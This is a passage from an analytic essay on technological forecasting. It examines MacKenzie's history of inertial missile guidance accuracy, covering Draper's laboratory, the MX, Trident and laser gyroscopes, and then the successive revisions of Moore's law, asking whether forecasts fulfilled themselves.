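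MacKenzie described Draper's work as heterogeneous engineering, the sociologist John Law's term for the idea that engineers who want a device to succeed have to organize people, money and institutions as well as hardware. Draper taught military officers at MIT, and some of them later controlled budgets. A week after Japan surrendered in 1945, he sent specifications for a bombing system to an Air Force laboratory commanded by his former student Lee Davis, and he had a study contract within a month. Later, the Air Force wanted Thor, a medium-range missile, in two years, and some of those involved doubted that anyone could build an inertial system for it in time. Draper spent an evening persuading Benjamin Blasingame, an officer whose thesis he had supervised, and Thor got inertial guidance.

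Draper also bargained over how his systems would be produced. In 1956 a Navy delegation asked him to develop the guidance system for Polaris, the first ballistic missile designed for launch from submerged submarines. Draper complained that industry had mismanaged the production of his earlier systems. Admiral William Raborn promised him full responsibility for the guidance system, including oversight of its manufacture. The Navy used similar arrangements for its later missiles.

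These stories come from the laboratory's own history. The laboratory had every reason to celebrate its founder, but little reason to invent his dependence on former students. The same history also describes a failure. In 1959 Draper, the most respected man in the field, predicted that the next generation of submarine missiles would require the submarine's position to be known to within 0.025 miles, and he used the prediction to persuade the Navy to pay for a better navigation system. His forecast was enough to get the system built, but the Navy kept its existing equipment even though the new system did well in sea trials in 1964.

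### The Air Force and the Navy

The Navy and the Air Force needed accuracy for different reasons. The Navy's early missiles were meant to threaten cities in retaliation, and their great advantage was that submarines could hide. Polaris A1 and A2 had CEPs of about 2 nautical miles. The A3 had a CEP of about 0.5 nautical miles, although the Navy had mainly asked for greater range and a larger payload. Land-based missiles were easier to make accurate because a silo does not move. Air Force officers also had a stronger interest in attacking Soviet silos.

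Poseidon, which the Navy began developing in 1965, could carry up to 14 small warheads and aim each at a separate target. Draper's engineers improved its gyroscopes and accelerometers, but the missile still relied on the submarine's navigation system for its launch position. The Secretary of Defense proposed a more accurate version for use against hard targets. For this version, the engineers added a sensor that sighted a star after the engines had stopped, which let the computer correct errors in the launch position. It never went into production. According to the Draper laboratory's history, this was because of political concern that it would give the United States the ability to strike first.

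The star sensor came back in the next missile, Trident I, which the Navy began developing in 1971. Soviet anti-submarine forces were improving, and the Navy wanted its submarines to have more ocean to hide in. Trident I therefore had to fly about 4,000 nautical miles instead of 2,000. Engineers had first offered much the same sensor as a way to improve accuracy, but now they used it to keep Trident I as accurate as Poseidon had been at half the distance. The Navy made destroying silos a central aim only with Trident II, whose guidance system went into development in 1981.

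This fits MacKenzie's argument well, because the knowledge stayed much the same while the sponsors' goals changed. It also fits Dosi's account, because the engineers kept improving gyroscopes and accelerometers whatever the sponsor wanted, and the Navy decided how to use the improvements.

### SABRE and the senators

The Air Force's most ambitious guidance programme was SABRE. It grew out of a late-1950s idea for eliminating gimbals, the pivoting supports that allow a stable platform to turn. Draper's engineers put the instruments inside a sphere and floated it in liquid within a larger sphere. They controlled the liquid's temperature precisely to reduce the errors that heat causes in the instruments. SABRE could also align itself using the Earth's gravity and rotation, and its designers meant it to guide the missile during re-entry as well as launch.

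The Air Force considered SABRE for Minuteman III but never deployed it. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Advanced Inertial Reference Sphere* (1997), which draws on MacKenzie's book, dates SABRE's cancellation to 1969. The technology continued under another name, as a package for measuring the performance of other guidance systems. Measuring a missile's accuracy is much less provocative than improving it, but the hardware for both can be nearly the same. In July 1976 the package flew on a Minuteman III without guiding it. By then the Air Force had hired Draper's laboratory to adapt the design for a new missile, the MX, which was to carry up to ten warheads accurate enough to destroy silos.

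Republican Senator Edward Brooke of Massachusetts had been trying to prevent this. He feared that if each side could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, both would be tempted to fire early in a crisis. In December 1969 President Nixon assured him in writing that the United States had no current programme to develop multiple warheads capable of destroying hard targets. The Senate Armed Services Committee restricted research on re-entry vehicles to yields and accuracies too low for attacking silos. In October 1971 the Defense Department even opposed a senator's proposal to give it more money to develop a weapon that could attack silos, arguing that such a weapon might give the Soviets a reason to strike first.

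Less than a year later, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Congress for $20 million for improved warheads. He had not told the White House, according to its file. Brooke wrote to Nixon asking for a clear statement of policy, and the president's staff discussed how to avoid giving him one. One adviser wanted the matter "fuzzed up enough to deprive him of an issue" without committing the government to a new strategy. The staff also noted that American missiles could already destroy more than half of the Soviet land-based force. A draft reply for Nixon said that maintaining security partly meant staying at the forefront of modern technology, which made better warheads sound like ordinary progress.

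In *Counterforce Strategy*, a 1974 speech, Senator Edmund Muskie said Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had started a national debate by proposing more accurate and destructive forces. Brooke and Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire offered an amendment during the same debate. McIntyre's chief of staff, Larry Smith, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Larry Smith, 1987* that the Senate was split fairly evenly.

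Smith also described reading the Air Force's request for the MX in 1976. The Air Force wanted 300 missiles and asked for about $78 million. He thought at least three-quarters of the money was for the missile itself and very little was for a way to protect it from attack. Even without technical training, he could work out that 300 missiles with ten or twelve accurate warheads each would threaten the whole Soviet land-based force, whatever the official policy was. McIntyre's committee cut the request by about 40 per cent and asked the president to explain what the missile was for. Committees in both houses said the only reason to proceed was to make American missiles more likely to survive an attack.

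Smith had taken sides in the fight and was recalling it eleven years later, but the outcome makes his complaint look reasonable. The Air Force eventually deployed 50 MX missiles in fixed silos, with the accurate guidance system and without the mobile basing that was supposed to protect them. Although Congress had limited the number of missiles, it got almost the opposite of the missile it had said it would fund.

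This accuracy was expensive. The guidance system had 19,000 parts, and in 1989 each of its three accelerometers cost $300,000 and took six months to make. Northrop, the manufacturer, had so much trouble that for a time the Air Force had missiles in silos without guidance systems. Nuclear Weapon Archive estimates that the system contributed only about 1 per cent of the missile's total inaccuracy, so even a perfect gyroscope would have made no measurable difference to accuracy.

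### The record in numbers

Published CEPs are hard to compare because some are specifications, some are calculations and some are estimates based on tests. Draper's laboratory also centers the CEP circle on the average landing point rather than the target, so a missile that always missed by the same distance in the same direction would have a very small CEP. Each date below is that of the test, deployment or document the figure belongs to.

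| Date | Missile | CEP (nautical miles) | CEP (metres) | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Thor | 1.0 | 1,850 | Specification | Draper |
| 1960 | Polaris A1 | 2.0 | 3,700 | Later account | Draper |
| 1960 | Atlas D, radio-inertial | 0.44 | 810 | Calculation, guidance errors only | *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System* |
| 1960 | Atlas D, all-inertial | 1.25 | 2,300 | Calculation, guidance errors only | *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System* |
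| 1961 | Titan II | 0.65 | 1,200 | Later account | Draper |
| Mid-1960s | Polaris A3 | 0.5 | 930 | Later account | Draper |
| 1972 | Minuteman III | 0.16 | 300 | Internal estimate | The White House |
| 1972 | Minuteman III, improved | 0.075 | 140 | Plan | The White House |
| 1990 | Trident II | Below 0.1 | Below 185 | Inferred from a more than twentyfold gain since Polaris | Draper |

Missile accuracy improved greatly overall, but not along a smooth curve like the one for chips. Accuracy depended on the type of missile and its mission as well as the date. In 1960 the choice between radio and inertial guidance made almost a threefold difference to the accuracy of the same missile.

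Secrecy could also make the trend look steeper than it was. In December 1982 The Christian Science Monitor's *The MX debate (continued)* reported that a good missile had a CEP of 3,000 feet in the early 1970s and 600 feet by the end of the decade, a fivefold improvement. The 1972 White House figure for Minuteman III converts to about 970 feet. If the newspaper's later figure was right, that missile had improved only about 1.6-fold.

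### Was accuracy inevitable?

An obvious alternative to MacKenzie's explanation is that two hostile superpowers were bound to build accurate missiles. Each had an enemy with valuable weapons in small, hard targets, and both calculated kill probability the same way. The White House file contains good evidence for this view. According to the file, officials gave various reasons for the new warheads, but the main purpose was to destroy silos. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted them because the American war plan gave first priority to attacking Soviet missile silos. This makes it hard to believe that Draper created the demand alone.

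Others could do Draper's technical work too. Autonetics, a division of North American Aviation, built the navigation system that the Navy chose for its Polaris submarines and won the original contract to guide Minuteman. Some version of inertial guidance would almost certainly have existed without him.

Strategic demand explains the general trend toward more accurate missiles better than it explains what the services bought and when. The Soviet Union was a rival throughout, yet the Air Force relaxed its accuracy requirement in the 1950s, the Navy was content for years with missiles unsuited to attacking silos, and the Defense Department turned down money for counterforce in 1971 before asking for it in 1972. Officials facing the same enemy disagreed about whether more accurate missiles would make the country safer or put it in more danger.

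The hardest evidence for MacKenzie to explain is the return of the two rejected technologies, SABRE in the MX and Poseidon's star sensor in Trident. It suggests that political opposition could delay accuracy but not prevent it. MacKenzie's theory offers an explanation: the opponents cancelled programmes but left the institution intact. Draper's laboratory kept its engineers, its patrons and a government contract that let it go on improving the same instruments. When the Air Force wanted an accurate missile again, the laboratory had a nearly ready design, which must have made accuracy look more inevitable than it would have if the team had dispersed in 1969. The team stayed together, so we can't know how much difference dispersing it would have made.

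Competition also worked partly through expectations. According to the White House staff, Laird's department argued that the Soviet Union would probably develop a severe threat to Minuteman and that the United States needed the same capability to avoid a political and psychological disadvantage. Brooke warned that Soviet leaders might interpret American accuracy as an attempt to disarm them. If both were right, each side's forecast about the other helped bring about the weapons it feared. Soviet missiles did become much more accurate during the 1970s. MacKenzie, publishing in 1990, had little chance to use the evidence from Soviet archives needed to tell whether their designers were reacting to the Americans or following their own plans.

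## What comparisons with other uses of inertial guidance show

Aircraft also navigated by gyroscopes and accelerometers, and some of the same American firms supplied them, but aircraft navigation hardly became more accurate. In 1963 engineers considered a mechanical gyroscope good enough for navigation if it drifted by about 0.01 degrees an hour, and that was still the usual figure for aircraft in the mid-1980s. American submarine missiles, by contrast, became more than twenty times as accurate between 1960 and 1990. If better instruments automatically led to greater accuracy, aircraft navigation should have improved steadily too.

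### What aircraft buyers wanted

With a drift of 0.01 degrees an hour, an aircraft's position error grows by roughly one nautical mile for each hour it flies. A nautical mile is about a sixtieth of a degree on the Earth's surface, so the drift accounts for 0.6 nautical miles of this and other errors for the rest. Civil aviation accepted an average error of up to 2 nautical miles an hour. After a six-hour ocean crossing an airliner might be 12 nautical miles out, but its pilot could then use radio beacons on land. A Minuteman III warhead had no beacons to correct its position and was supposed to land within about 0.16 nautical miles of its target.

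Airlines cared more about what a system cost to buy, maintain and repair over its life. They also wanted it to be ready quickly so that it would not delay take-off. Draper's fluid-floated gyroscopes were very accurate but difficult to make and therefore expensive. The requirements for military aircraft fell somewhere in between. By the late 1970s the US Air Force wanted an error of no more than 0.8 nautical miles an hour in its fighters, even though violent manoeuvres put more strain on the instruments. It also needed accurate velocity readings for releasing bombs and missiles.

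This is good evidence that the direction of improvement depends on what sponsors want. It is weaker evidence for a self-fulfilling prophecy, because an airline could decide that an error of 2 nautical miles an hour was good enough without a forecast. Expectations mattered more when a new kind of gyroscope appeared.

### A gyroscope made of light

In *From the Luminiferous Ether to the Boeing 757*, a chapter of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie traces the laser gyroscope back to an experiment unrelated to navigation. In 1913 the French physicist Georges Sagnac put a ring of mirrors on a turntable and sent two beams of light around it in opposite directions. When the turntable rotated, the beams' interference pattern shifted. Sagnac took this as proof of the ether, the substance physicists had thought carried light, although relativity explains the result equally well.

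The effect was too small for much practical use. When Albert Michelson and Henry Gale used it to detect the Earth's rotation in 1925, they needed a circuit of pipes about a mile long. A US Air Force laboratory later tried to miniaturise their experiment and failed. The laser made a compact version possible, and on 7 January 1963 Warren Macek's team at Sperry Rand detected rotation with four lasers arranged in a square, a metre on each side.

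In a laser gyroscope, light travels round a closed path in both directions. If the device rotates, the light going with the rotation has slightly further to travel before it gets back to its starting point, which has moved on in the meantime. The light going the other way has slightly less far to travel. A laser can sustain only wavelengths that fit its path a whole number of times, so the two beams settle at slightly different frequencies. When they combine on a detector, the brightness rises and falls at the difference between those frequencies:

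beats per second = 4 × enclosed area × rotation rate ÷ (wavelength × path length)

The rotation rate is in radians per second. For a ring the size of Sperry's using red light, a rotation of 0.01 degrees an hour would produce one beat about every 13 seconds. Because each beat is a separate event, a computer can count them.

Sperry's prototype detected rotation only down to 20 degrees a minute, or 1,200 degrees an hour. It was also far larger than a mechanical gyroscope, which was about two inches across. A more serious problem was that imperfect mirrors scattered some light from each beam into the other. At low rotation rates, this pulled the beams' frequencies together until they were equal and the beats disappeared, an effect called lock-in. Lock-in could occur at any rate below 200 degrees an hour, which is more than ten times the Earth's rotation rate.

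Sperry tried to prevent lock-in with optical components that kept the two frequencies apart. Joseph Killpatrick's team at Honeywell instead shook the whole gyroscope so that it never spent long at a low rotation rate. Many engineers disliked this because part of the laser gyroscope's appeal was its lack of moving parts. Killpatrick also found that regular shaking let small errors build up each time the motion reversed, so the team made the shaking slightly random. In 1964 they mounted a laser gyroscope on a granite block with a large spring, set the block swinging, and measured the Earth's rotation with considerable accuracy.

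### A forecast that was years late

Sperry's managers had rejected Macek's original proposal as infeasible, and even after the prototype laser gyroscope worked, the company avoided calling it a gyroscope because nothing in it spun. Macek understood that the managers would find the device harder to dismiss if competing firms took it seriously. His team published its results within weeks and demonstrated the device to Philip Klass, an influential technical journalist. Members of the Honeywell team learned of it from Klass's article and eventually did better with it than Sperry did.

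Firms' existing products influenced how they responded to the laser gyroscope. Autonetics already sold successful high-accuracy instruments and had little reason to put a new one into production. Draper considered the laser gyroscope a distraction from perfecting the floated kind. Honeywell had no successful navigation system to protect and saw a chance to enter a market that had largely excluded it.

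In 1966 the Honeywell team could measure 0.1 degrees an hour and expected to reach 0.01 within a year, but it took until 1974. Early devices typically lasted less than 200 hours, partly because helium leaked through the quartz block, and the engineers had to change the block, the mirrors, the seals and the cathode. Honeywell's own funding almost stopped, but the company then won a $2.5 million Navy contract for guidance systems for tactical missiles, which could tolerate much more drift than aircraft navigation. The contract let the team keep improving a gyroscope that was not yet good enough for the market it wanted.

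The team's optimism helped keep the work going, but it didn't make the device accurate on schedule. In May 1975 Honeywell submitted a complete system for testing at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. The official report concluded that the system's error appeared to be less than 1 nautical mile an hour, which made it competitive with mechanical systems but no better than the best of them.

### Winning the airliners

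Boeing was then designing the 757 and 767, and some of its engineers wanted laser gyroscopes. The gyroscopes started quickly, their digital output suited the aircraft's computers, and their makers promised high reliability. According to MacKenzie, the glamour of lasers also fitted the advanced image Boeing wanted for the aircraft.

Honeywell would have to build a factory before it had a contract, so engineers from Honeywell and Boeing met at a colleague's house the night before a meeting with Honeywell's managers. At the meeting, the Boeing engineers told the managers that the laser gyroscope would not go on the aircraft unless Honeywell invested. Managers at both companies eventually agreed.

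An industry committee had to set the size of the box for the navigation system. The best mechanical systems were substantially smaller than Honeywell's laser system, so a small box would have excluded the laser system however well it worked. Before the decisive meeting in 1978, Honeywell lobbied every member of the committee and bought advertisements at airport gates for delegates to see as they left their planes. The committee chose a box 25 per cent larger than the mechanical systems needed.

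Honeywell also set a low price, partly because it forecast that the military would buy 12,000 laser systems for its aircraft. The forecast was far too optimistic, or at least premature, as large military orders came only in the mid-1980s. But the low price helped Honeywell win the Boeing contract, and the systems succeeded in airliners before they were accepted in military aircraft. This is close to Merton's original idea of a mistaken belief that helps bring about what it predicts. In the mid-1980s, though, most people in the industry thought Honeywell had still not recovered its investment.

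### The revolution that firms prepared for

After the 1975 test, other makers of navigation systems had to decide whether they could compete in the 1980s without a laser gyroscope. All the major firms except Delco, a division of General Motors, decided that going without one was too risky. They put money into lasers and reduced or stopped work on mechanical gyroscopes. At Kearfott, a new mechanical design called Virex was doing well, but the head of engineering moved its resources to lasers after hearing of Honeywell's success. One supporter of lasers told MacKenzie that even a better mechanical gyroscope would lose because "it doesn't have the technology charisma".

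By the end of the 1980s laser systems seemed clearly better for aircraft. MacKenzie sees an element of self-fulfilling prophecy in this, because a technology's performance depends partly on how much money people spend developing it. Supporters of mechanical gyroscopes said the devices could still match lasers with equal funding, but nobody would pay to find out. The best evidence that belief mattered is that firms moved money to lasers before lasers had a clear advantage in accuracy, size or production cost.

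The main objection to this explanation is that buyers may have preferred lasers because they were more reliable. Honeywell advertised an average of 8,000 hours between failures on the 757 and 767, far more than older mechanical systems achieved in military aircraft. Sceptics, who like Honeywell had products to sell, replied that military aircraft are harder on equipment, that the larger box kept Honeywell's system cool, and that newer electronics explained much of the difference. Even if the sceptics were right, Honeywell's success at Holloman had given firms a reasonable basis for expecting lasers to improve.

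Delco developed a gyroscope that detects rotation through the vibrations of a small hemisphere, which rings like a wine glass. The company believed it would be more reliable than a laser gyroscope and better able to withstand the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Delco's engineers wanted competitors for the same reason Macek had, but got none.

### Why long-range missiles kept the spinning wheel

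In 1984 Honeywell received $60.9 million and Litton $74.8 million to develop laser guidance for a proposed missile, the Small ICBM. The missile needed gyroscopes 100 to 1,000 times better than those in aircraft. All figures below are from MacKenzie's chapter.

| Date | Device or requirement | Gyroscope (degrees per hour) | Navigation (nautical miles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | First laser gyroscope, slowest rotation tested | 1,200 | – |
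| 1963 | Mechanical gyroscope for aircraft navigation | 0.01 | About 1 |
| 1966 | Honeywell laser gyroscope, rotation it could measure | 0.1 | – |
| 1975 | Honeywell laser system, laboratory test | – | 0.64 |
| Late 1970s | US Air Force requirement for fighters | – | 0.8 |
| 1978 | Error acceptable in civil aircraft | – | 2 |
| 1984 | Small ICBM requirement | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | – |

A missile steers for only a few minutes, so it may seem odd that it needs such a low drift rate. The demanding part comes before launch, when the guidance system has to work out which way it is facing without outside help. It can do this by sensing the Earth's rotation, but it cannot distinguish that rotation from its own drift. The resulting error is approximately:

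heading error in radians = drift rate ÷ (15 degrees per hour × cosine of latitude)

At a latitude of 45 degrees and a range of 5,500 nautical miles, a drift of 0.01 degrees an hour would send the warhead about 3.2 nautical miles to one side. A drift of 0.0001 degrees an hour would reduce the miss to about 60 metres. Unlike an airliner, a simple ballistic warhead cannot correct a heading error during the flight.

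The Air Force concluded that laser gyroscopes could not meet the requirement and chose to modify the MX's mechanical guidance instead. Draper's laboratory was not a neutral adviser on the decision, because it had designed the MX system. Still, the required drift was close to what engineers believed was a physical limit for laser gyroscopes of that size. The belief and investment that had made the laser gyroscope the standard choice for aircraft did not make it good enough for this missile.

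### The missing Soviet comparison

The Soviet Union would be a particularly useful comparison because its military goals were similar and its institutions very different, but the evidence is thin. Soviet groups were among those that began work on laser gyroscopes soon after news of Sperry's success spread, which suggests that they followed American developments. We can infer little from this about the guidance of Soviet long-range missiles.

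Accuracy figures are not much help either. Western analysts could estimate where a Soviet test warhead landed, but they had to infer its aim point, from which CEP is measured. Even good figures would not show whether Soviet designers were reacting to American missiles. Records of what the designers expected and why they chose their accuracy targets would be much better evidence.

### Accuracy from satellites

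A country that wants accurate missiles today can also use satellite navigation. In *Emerging Accuracy of Ballistic Missile Guidance Systems*, Arthur and Kemp (2025) simulated complete missile flights with inertial guidance alone and with satellite data added. They included instrument errors, irregularities in the Earth's gravity and the effects of the atmosphere. They handled uncertain quantities with Monte Carlo sampling, repeating the calculation many times with randomly chosen values to see how widely the results scattered. This let them separate how much each source of error contributed to the miss, both for warheads that could manoeuvre during re-entry and for those that could not.

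Combining the two methods can give a position accurate to less than a metre at intercontinental range, according to a summary of the study in Science & Global Security's *In the Journal* (2025). This requires satellites that cover the whole globe and a re-entry vehicle that can manoeuvre enough. A satellite fix helps because it measures the vehicle's actual position, whether a bad gyroscope or an unexpected wind pushed it off course. But a warhead that cannot steer cannot use a fix it receives after the engines have stopped. The result comes from a simulation, so it shows what such a system could achieve in principle, not that anyone has achieved it.

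These findings count against a strong version of the social account. MacKenzie's history makes missile accuracy look like the work of a specialised laboratory and its patrons. But satellite navigation lets a government benefit from decades of work that others paid for, much of it for purposes other than guiding missiles, and stopping one missile programme would not stop that work.

General progress is not enough to produce an accurate missile, however. Somebody still has to pay for a re-entry vehicle that can manoeuvre, and an enemy may jam the satellite signals. Resistance to jamming was one of the main reasons the American services chose inertial guidance over radio. A government planning for nuclear war might therefore avoid relying on satellites, while one planning a conventional strike might accept the risk. According to Science & Global Security, sub-metre accuracy could make conventional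 explosives useful at intercontinental range. In another paper in the same volume, Eli Sanchez concludes that very accurate hypersonic gliders might disable missile silos by impact alone.

Limits on nuclear warheads, such as those the Senate Armed Services Committee once imposed, would not necessarily cover such weapons. The history of aircraft navigation also does not show that governments could have held back missile accuracy indefinitely. Airlines did not pursue greater accuracy because they had little use for it, but a government that gave it up would have to keep refusing something that its armed forces wanted and that a rival might acquire.

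## What published papers and company records show about Moore's law

Gordon Moore published his forecasts of the growth of chips, so they are easier to check against what happened than those of missile makers, who kept most of theirs secret. He made the first forecast in 1965, revised it in 1975 and reviewed both versions in 1995. Moore's law changed a good deal over those thirty years.

### The cheapest chip

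Moore (1965) made an argument about cost in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. He was then research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. The integrated circuit, which combines several components on one piece of silicon, was only a few years old, and many customers still wanted to buy separate transistors and design their own circuits. Moore (1995) recalled in a talk, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, that he had mainly wanted to convince people that integrated circuits had a future. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the article began as an internal Fairchild paper on what to expect over the next ten years.

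Chip makers process a thin slice of silicon, called a wafer, and cut it into chips. In 1965 a simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it had, because a fuller chip used the same amount of silicon and the same package. Doubling the number of components therefore nearly halved the cost of each one. But extra components also gave defects more chances to ruin the chip. The yield, the share of chips that worked, fell, and the working chips had to cover the cost of the faulty ones:

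cost per working component = cost of making one chip ÷ (components per chip × yield)

Suppose a chip costs $10 to make. With 10 components and a 90 per cent yield, each working component costs $1.11. With 50 components and a 60 per cent yield, the cost drops to 33 cents. With 100 components and a yield of only 20 per cent, it rises to 50 cents. The cost per component forms a U, and the bottom of the U marks the number of components at which each one is cheapest. Moore put that number at about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965. As manufacturing improved, he expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component.

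One argument against integration was that yields would collapse. If one transistor in five is faulty and the faults are independent, only about 17 per cent of eight-transistor chips will work. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* explains that this was too pessimistic because defects take up space. A single defect can ruin two neighbouring transistors, so when transistors are packed closely together, fewer chips are lost than this calculation predicts.

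To get from the cost curves to a figure for 1975, Moore drew a line through the number of components on actual chips. He assumed that the most complex chip available would be close to the bottom of the U-shaped cost curve, because costs rose so steeply beyond it. On his line, the number of components started at one transistor in 1959 and doubled every year. Sixteen doublings give 65,536, which he rounded to 65,000.

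The line had very few points. The Computer History Museum counts five, and van Gerven (2023), in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, counts four. The forecast depended heavily on which points were used. The cost curves give 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965, a doubling about every 15 or 16 months. Extended to 1975, that rate gives about 11,000 components, a sixth of Moore's forecast. Moore said in 1995 that he had not expected the estimate to be precise.

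Moore was more confident that such a chip was possible. At 1965 manufacturing tolerances, a quarter of a square inch could hold 65,000 components, and he saw no fundamental obstacle to perfect yields. "Only the engineering effort is needed," he wrote. He was less sure that anyone should build it, since it might be cheaper to assemble large systems from smaller chips. Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the calculation also left out the cost of designing chips and building factories, and took demand for granted.

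Moore originally predicted that firms would put more components on a chip because this made each component cheaper. His argument did not depend on anyone believing in a trend.

### The first ten years

In 1979 Moore acknowledged that between 1965 and 1968 the industry had not produced chips as complex as his forecast allowed. Complex chips tended to be specific to one customer's system, so makers had to design many different chips and sold few of each. Tuomi quotes Moore recalling discussions of how to handle several hundred new types a week, some in volumes of only 10. The solution was to make chips that many customers could use. Intel, which Moore co-founded in 1968, concentrated first on memory chips and then on microprocessors, which customers could program themselves.

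By 1975 the most complex chip on Moore's graph had about 32,000 components. That was half the number he had forecast in 1965, or one year behind his predicted annual doubling, which is impressive for a ten-year forecast based on a handful of points. The self-fulfilling account does not easily explain this accuracy, because the industry came close to the forecast before many people outside it had heard of the prediction. According to van Gerven, the 1965 article attracted little attention when it appeared, and the name "Moore's law" came more than a decade later. Falling costs and products that sold in large numbers explain this period better than a shared belief in annual doubling.

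### Why Moore slowed the rate

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area. Engineers could draw finer lines on the silicon, which let them fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. He attributed the rest, a factor of about 100, to "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less space on the gaps that isolate components from one another:

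20 × 32 × 100 = 64,000

Tuomi objects that this total is twice the 32,000 components that Moore plotted for 1975. With the plotted figure, cleverness accounts for a factor of 50. The correction makes little difference to Moore's main point, because cleverness would still have contributed more than either other factor.

Moore thought the gains from clever design were nearly exhausted. His most advanced example was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a type of memory that passes packets of electric charge from one electrode to the next. A CCD needs no separate contacts to the components inside the memory, so they can sit almost side by side. Moore estimated that better design could at most quadruple the number of components on a chip again. After that, growth would depend on larger chips and finer lines, and he expected the number of components to double about every two years by the end of the decade.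 His own figures implied a slightly faster rate, since growth from 1959 to 1975 without the gains from design would have been 640-fold, a doubling about every 21 months.

Moore's forecast put the slowdown about five years later because he knew what Intel was planning. Intel was almost ready to announce a CCD memory with four times the capacity, and engineers were working on one four times larger again. These chips would have kept the industry close to annual doubling for a while. Then engineers discovered that ordinary packaging materials gave off alpha particles, which could destroy the charge that stored a bit of information. CCDs were especially sensitive to these particles, and Intel never sold the larger memories. The growth rate dropped immediately. Moore had expected chips with several million components within ten years, but doubling every two years from 32,000 would give only about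 a million over the same period.

MacKenzie's supercomputer example could not show whether designers were following a forecast or the limits it summarised, because both implied much the same target. In the late 1970s, the forecast and the limits diverged, and chips followed the limits. Intel had expected the larger memories and put engineers to work on them, but that did not make the memories reliable. The episode is weaker evidence about what happens when a whole industry plans around a forecast, since Moore said in 2005 that he didn't think anybody had been planning their business around the 1975 version.

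### One name for several laws

The management scholar Ethan Mollick, who interviewed Moore, argued in 2006 that Moore's law is a series of different laws, each replacing the last as the industry changed, and that their shared name made them look like one accurate prediction. Tuomi describes similar changes. In 1965 Moore was counting components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but by 1975 he was counting them on the most complex chip available. Later versions measured things other than component counts.

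| Date | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth over ten years at that rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1 year | About 1,000-fold | Moore |
| 1975 | Components on the most complex chip | 2 years, by the end of the decade | 32-fold | Moore |
| 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months | About 100-fold | Tuomi |
| Early 1990s | Microprocessor power | 18 months | About 100-fold | Tuomi |
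| 1990s | Computing power at a fixed cost | 18 months | About 100-fold | Tuomi |

Early counts included every component on a chip, but since the mid-1970s the usual count has included only transistors. A memory chip that stored 16,384 bits in 1975 had roughly one transistor and one capacitor for each bit, so it had about 33,000 components by the old method and 16,000 by the new one. If counts double every two years, that difference equals two years of progress.

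Mollick found that the choice of chips also helped to keep the line straight. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, the years when the industry fell short. Moore wanted to show the most complex chips that firms could make economically, and he found none from those years that came close. But when his Intel co-founder Robert Noyce reproduced the graph in *Science* in 1977, the label no longer limited it to complex circuits. Readers saw what looked like almost twenty years of unbroken growth in chips generally. By the early 1980s, people were applying the law mainly to memory chips. Microprocessors had fewer transistors for their size and would have fallen below the curve. When microprocessors became more important, people applied the law to them again, often by measuring their speed instead.

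Moore's law was partly revised to fit what had already happened. Mollick measured memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months. The trend was fairly regular, but nobody had forecast that figure. Moore had said only that the doubling time would be closer to two years than to one, so the actual rate could be adopted as the law afterwards. Mollick also could not find anyone who knew where the popular figure of 18 months came from. In 1975, however, Moore announced the slower rate before it appeared in the data. His rate was roughly right, though his timing was wrong.

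Moore joked in 1995 that people now used "Moore's law" for almost anything about semiconductors that made a straight line on a logarithmic graph.

### Whether a changing prophecy can fulfil itself

Moore's own papers show that the doubling time rose abruptly in the mid-1970s, from one year to about two. An expectation of annual doubling cannot have produced the slower growth that followed. MacKenzie, however, wrote that the annual doubling had "held remarkably well" since 1959, with at most a gradual increase in the doubling time in recent years.

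MacKenzie's theory can still hold despite the mistake. The supercomputer designers he studied needed only a rate that everyone in the industry accepted at the time, so chip makers might have followed one expected rate in 1970 and another in 1985. But if the expected rate changed, the theory loses its most striking evidence, because the long straight line no longer represents one expectation that people kept meeting. Each version of the law needs separate evidence that firms planned around it. And if the theory allows people to change the expected rate whenever chips fall behind, no result could count against it.

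Tuomi goes further and argues that Moore's law was never valid and never drove the industry. He attributes chips' rapid improvement to unusual economic conditions, in which the supply of new technology drove development and customers' needs had little influence. He makes a good case that the popular versions of the law were inaccurate, but an inaccurate law can still influence people. A manager who expects competitors to double the capacity of their chips in about two years has a reason to hurry, whether doubling actually takes 18 months or 26.

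IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* compares the law to the laws of economics, which depend on how hard goods are to make but also on what people want and what influential institutions announce. Moore's law could plausibly work this way, but whether it did at a particular firm depends on what the firm decided and when.

### Forecasts that came from company plans

Moore based his forecasts partly on his employers' plans. Tuomi notes that the data for the 1965 line included a circuit still under development, and the 1975 forecast depended on Intel's unreleased memory chips. Moore told Mollick that his position gave him a year or two's advance knowledge of the industry. In these cases, the engineers' plans helped produce both the forecast and the chips that were supposed to confirm it. Outsiders who saw only the published graph would have overestimated Moore's ability to predict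 the future, and could easily have concluded that the forecast was driving the industry.

A prophecy can fulfil itself only if the forecast influences the plan. The historian Christophe Lécuyer has studied the records of Fairchild and Intel. Those records are the obvious place to look for a chip whose designers based their target on Moore's curve, as the ETA10's designer based his on the expected rate.

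Participants came to believe that the law had influenced the industry. The physicist and engineer Carver Mead, who gave the law its name, took Moore's latest graphs to universities, electronics companies and the military. He also showed that transistors worked better as they became smaller, when many people assumed the opposite, which gave his audiences a technical reason to believe the forecast. Van Gerven quotes Mead as saying that the law is really about people's belief in the future and their willingness to work for it. Moore agreed that the law had become more or less self-fulfilling, and said on its fiftieth anniversary that it "almost drove the semiconductor industry". Few people were better placed to judge, but these remarks include no example of a chip that would have been different without the law.

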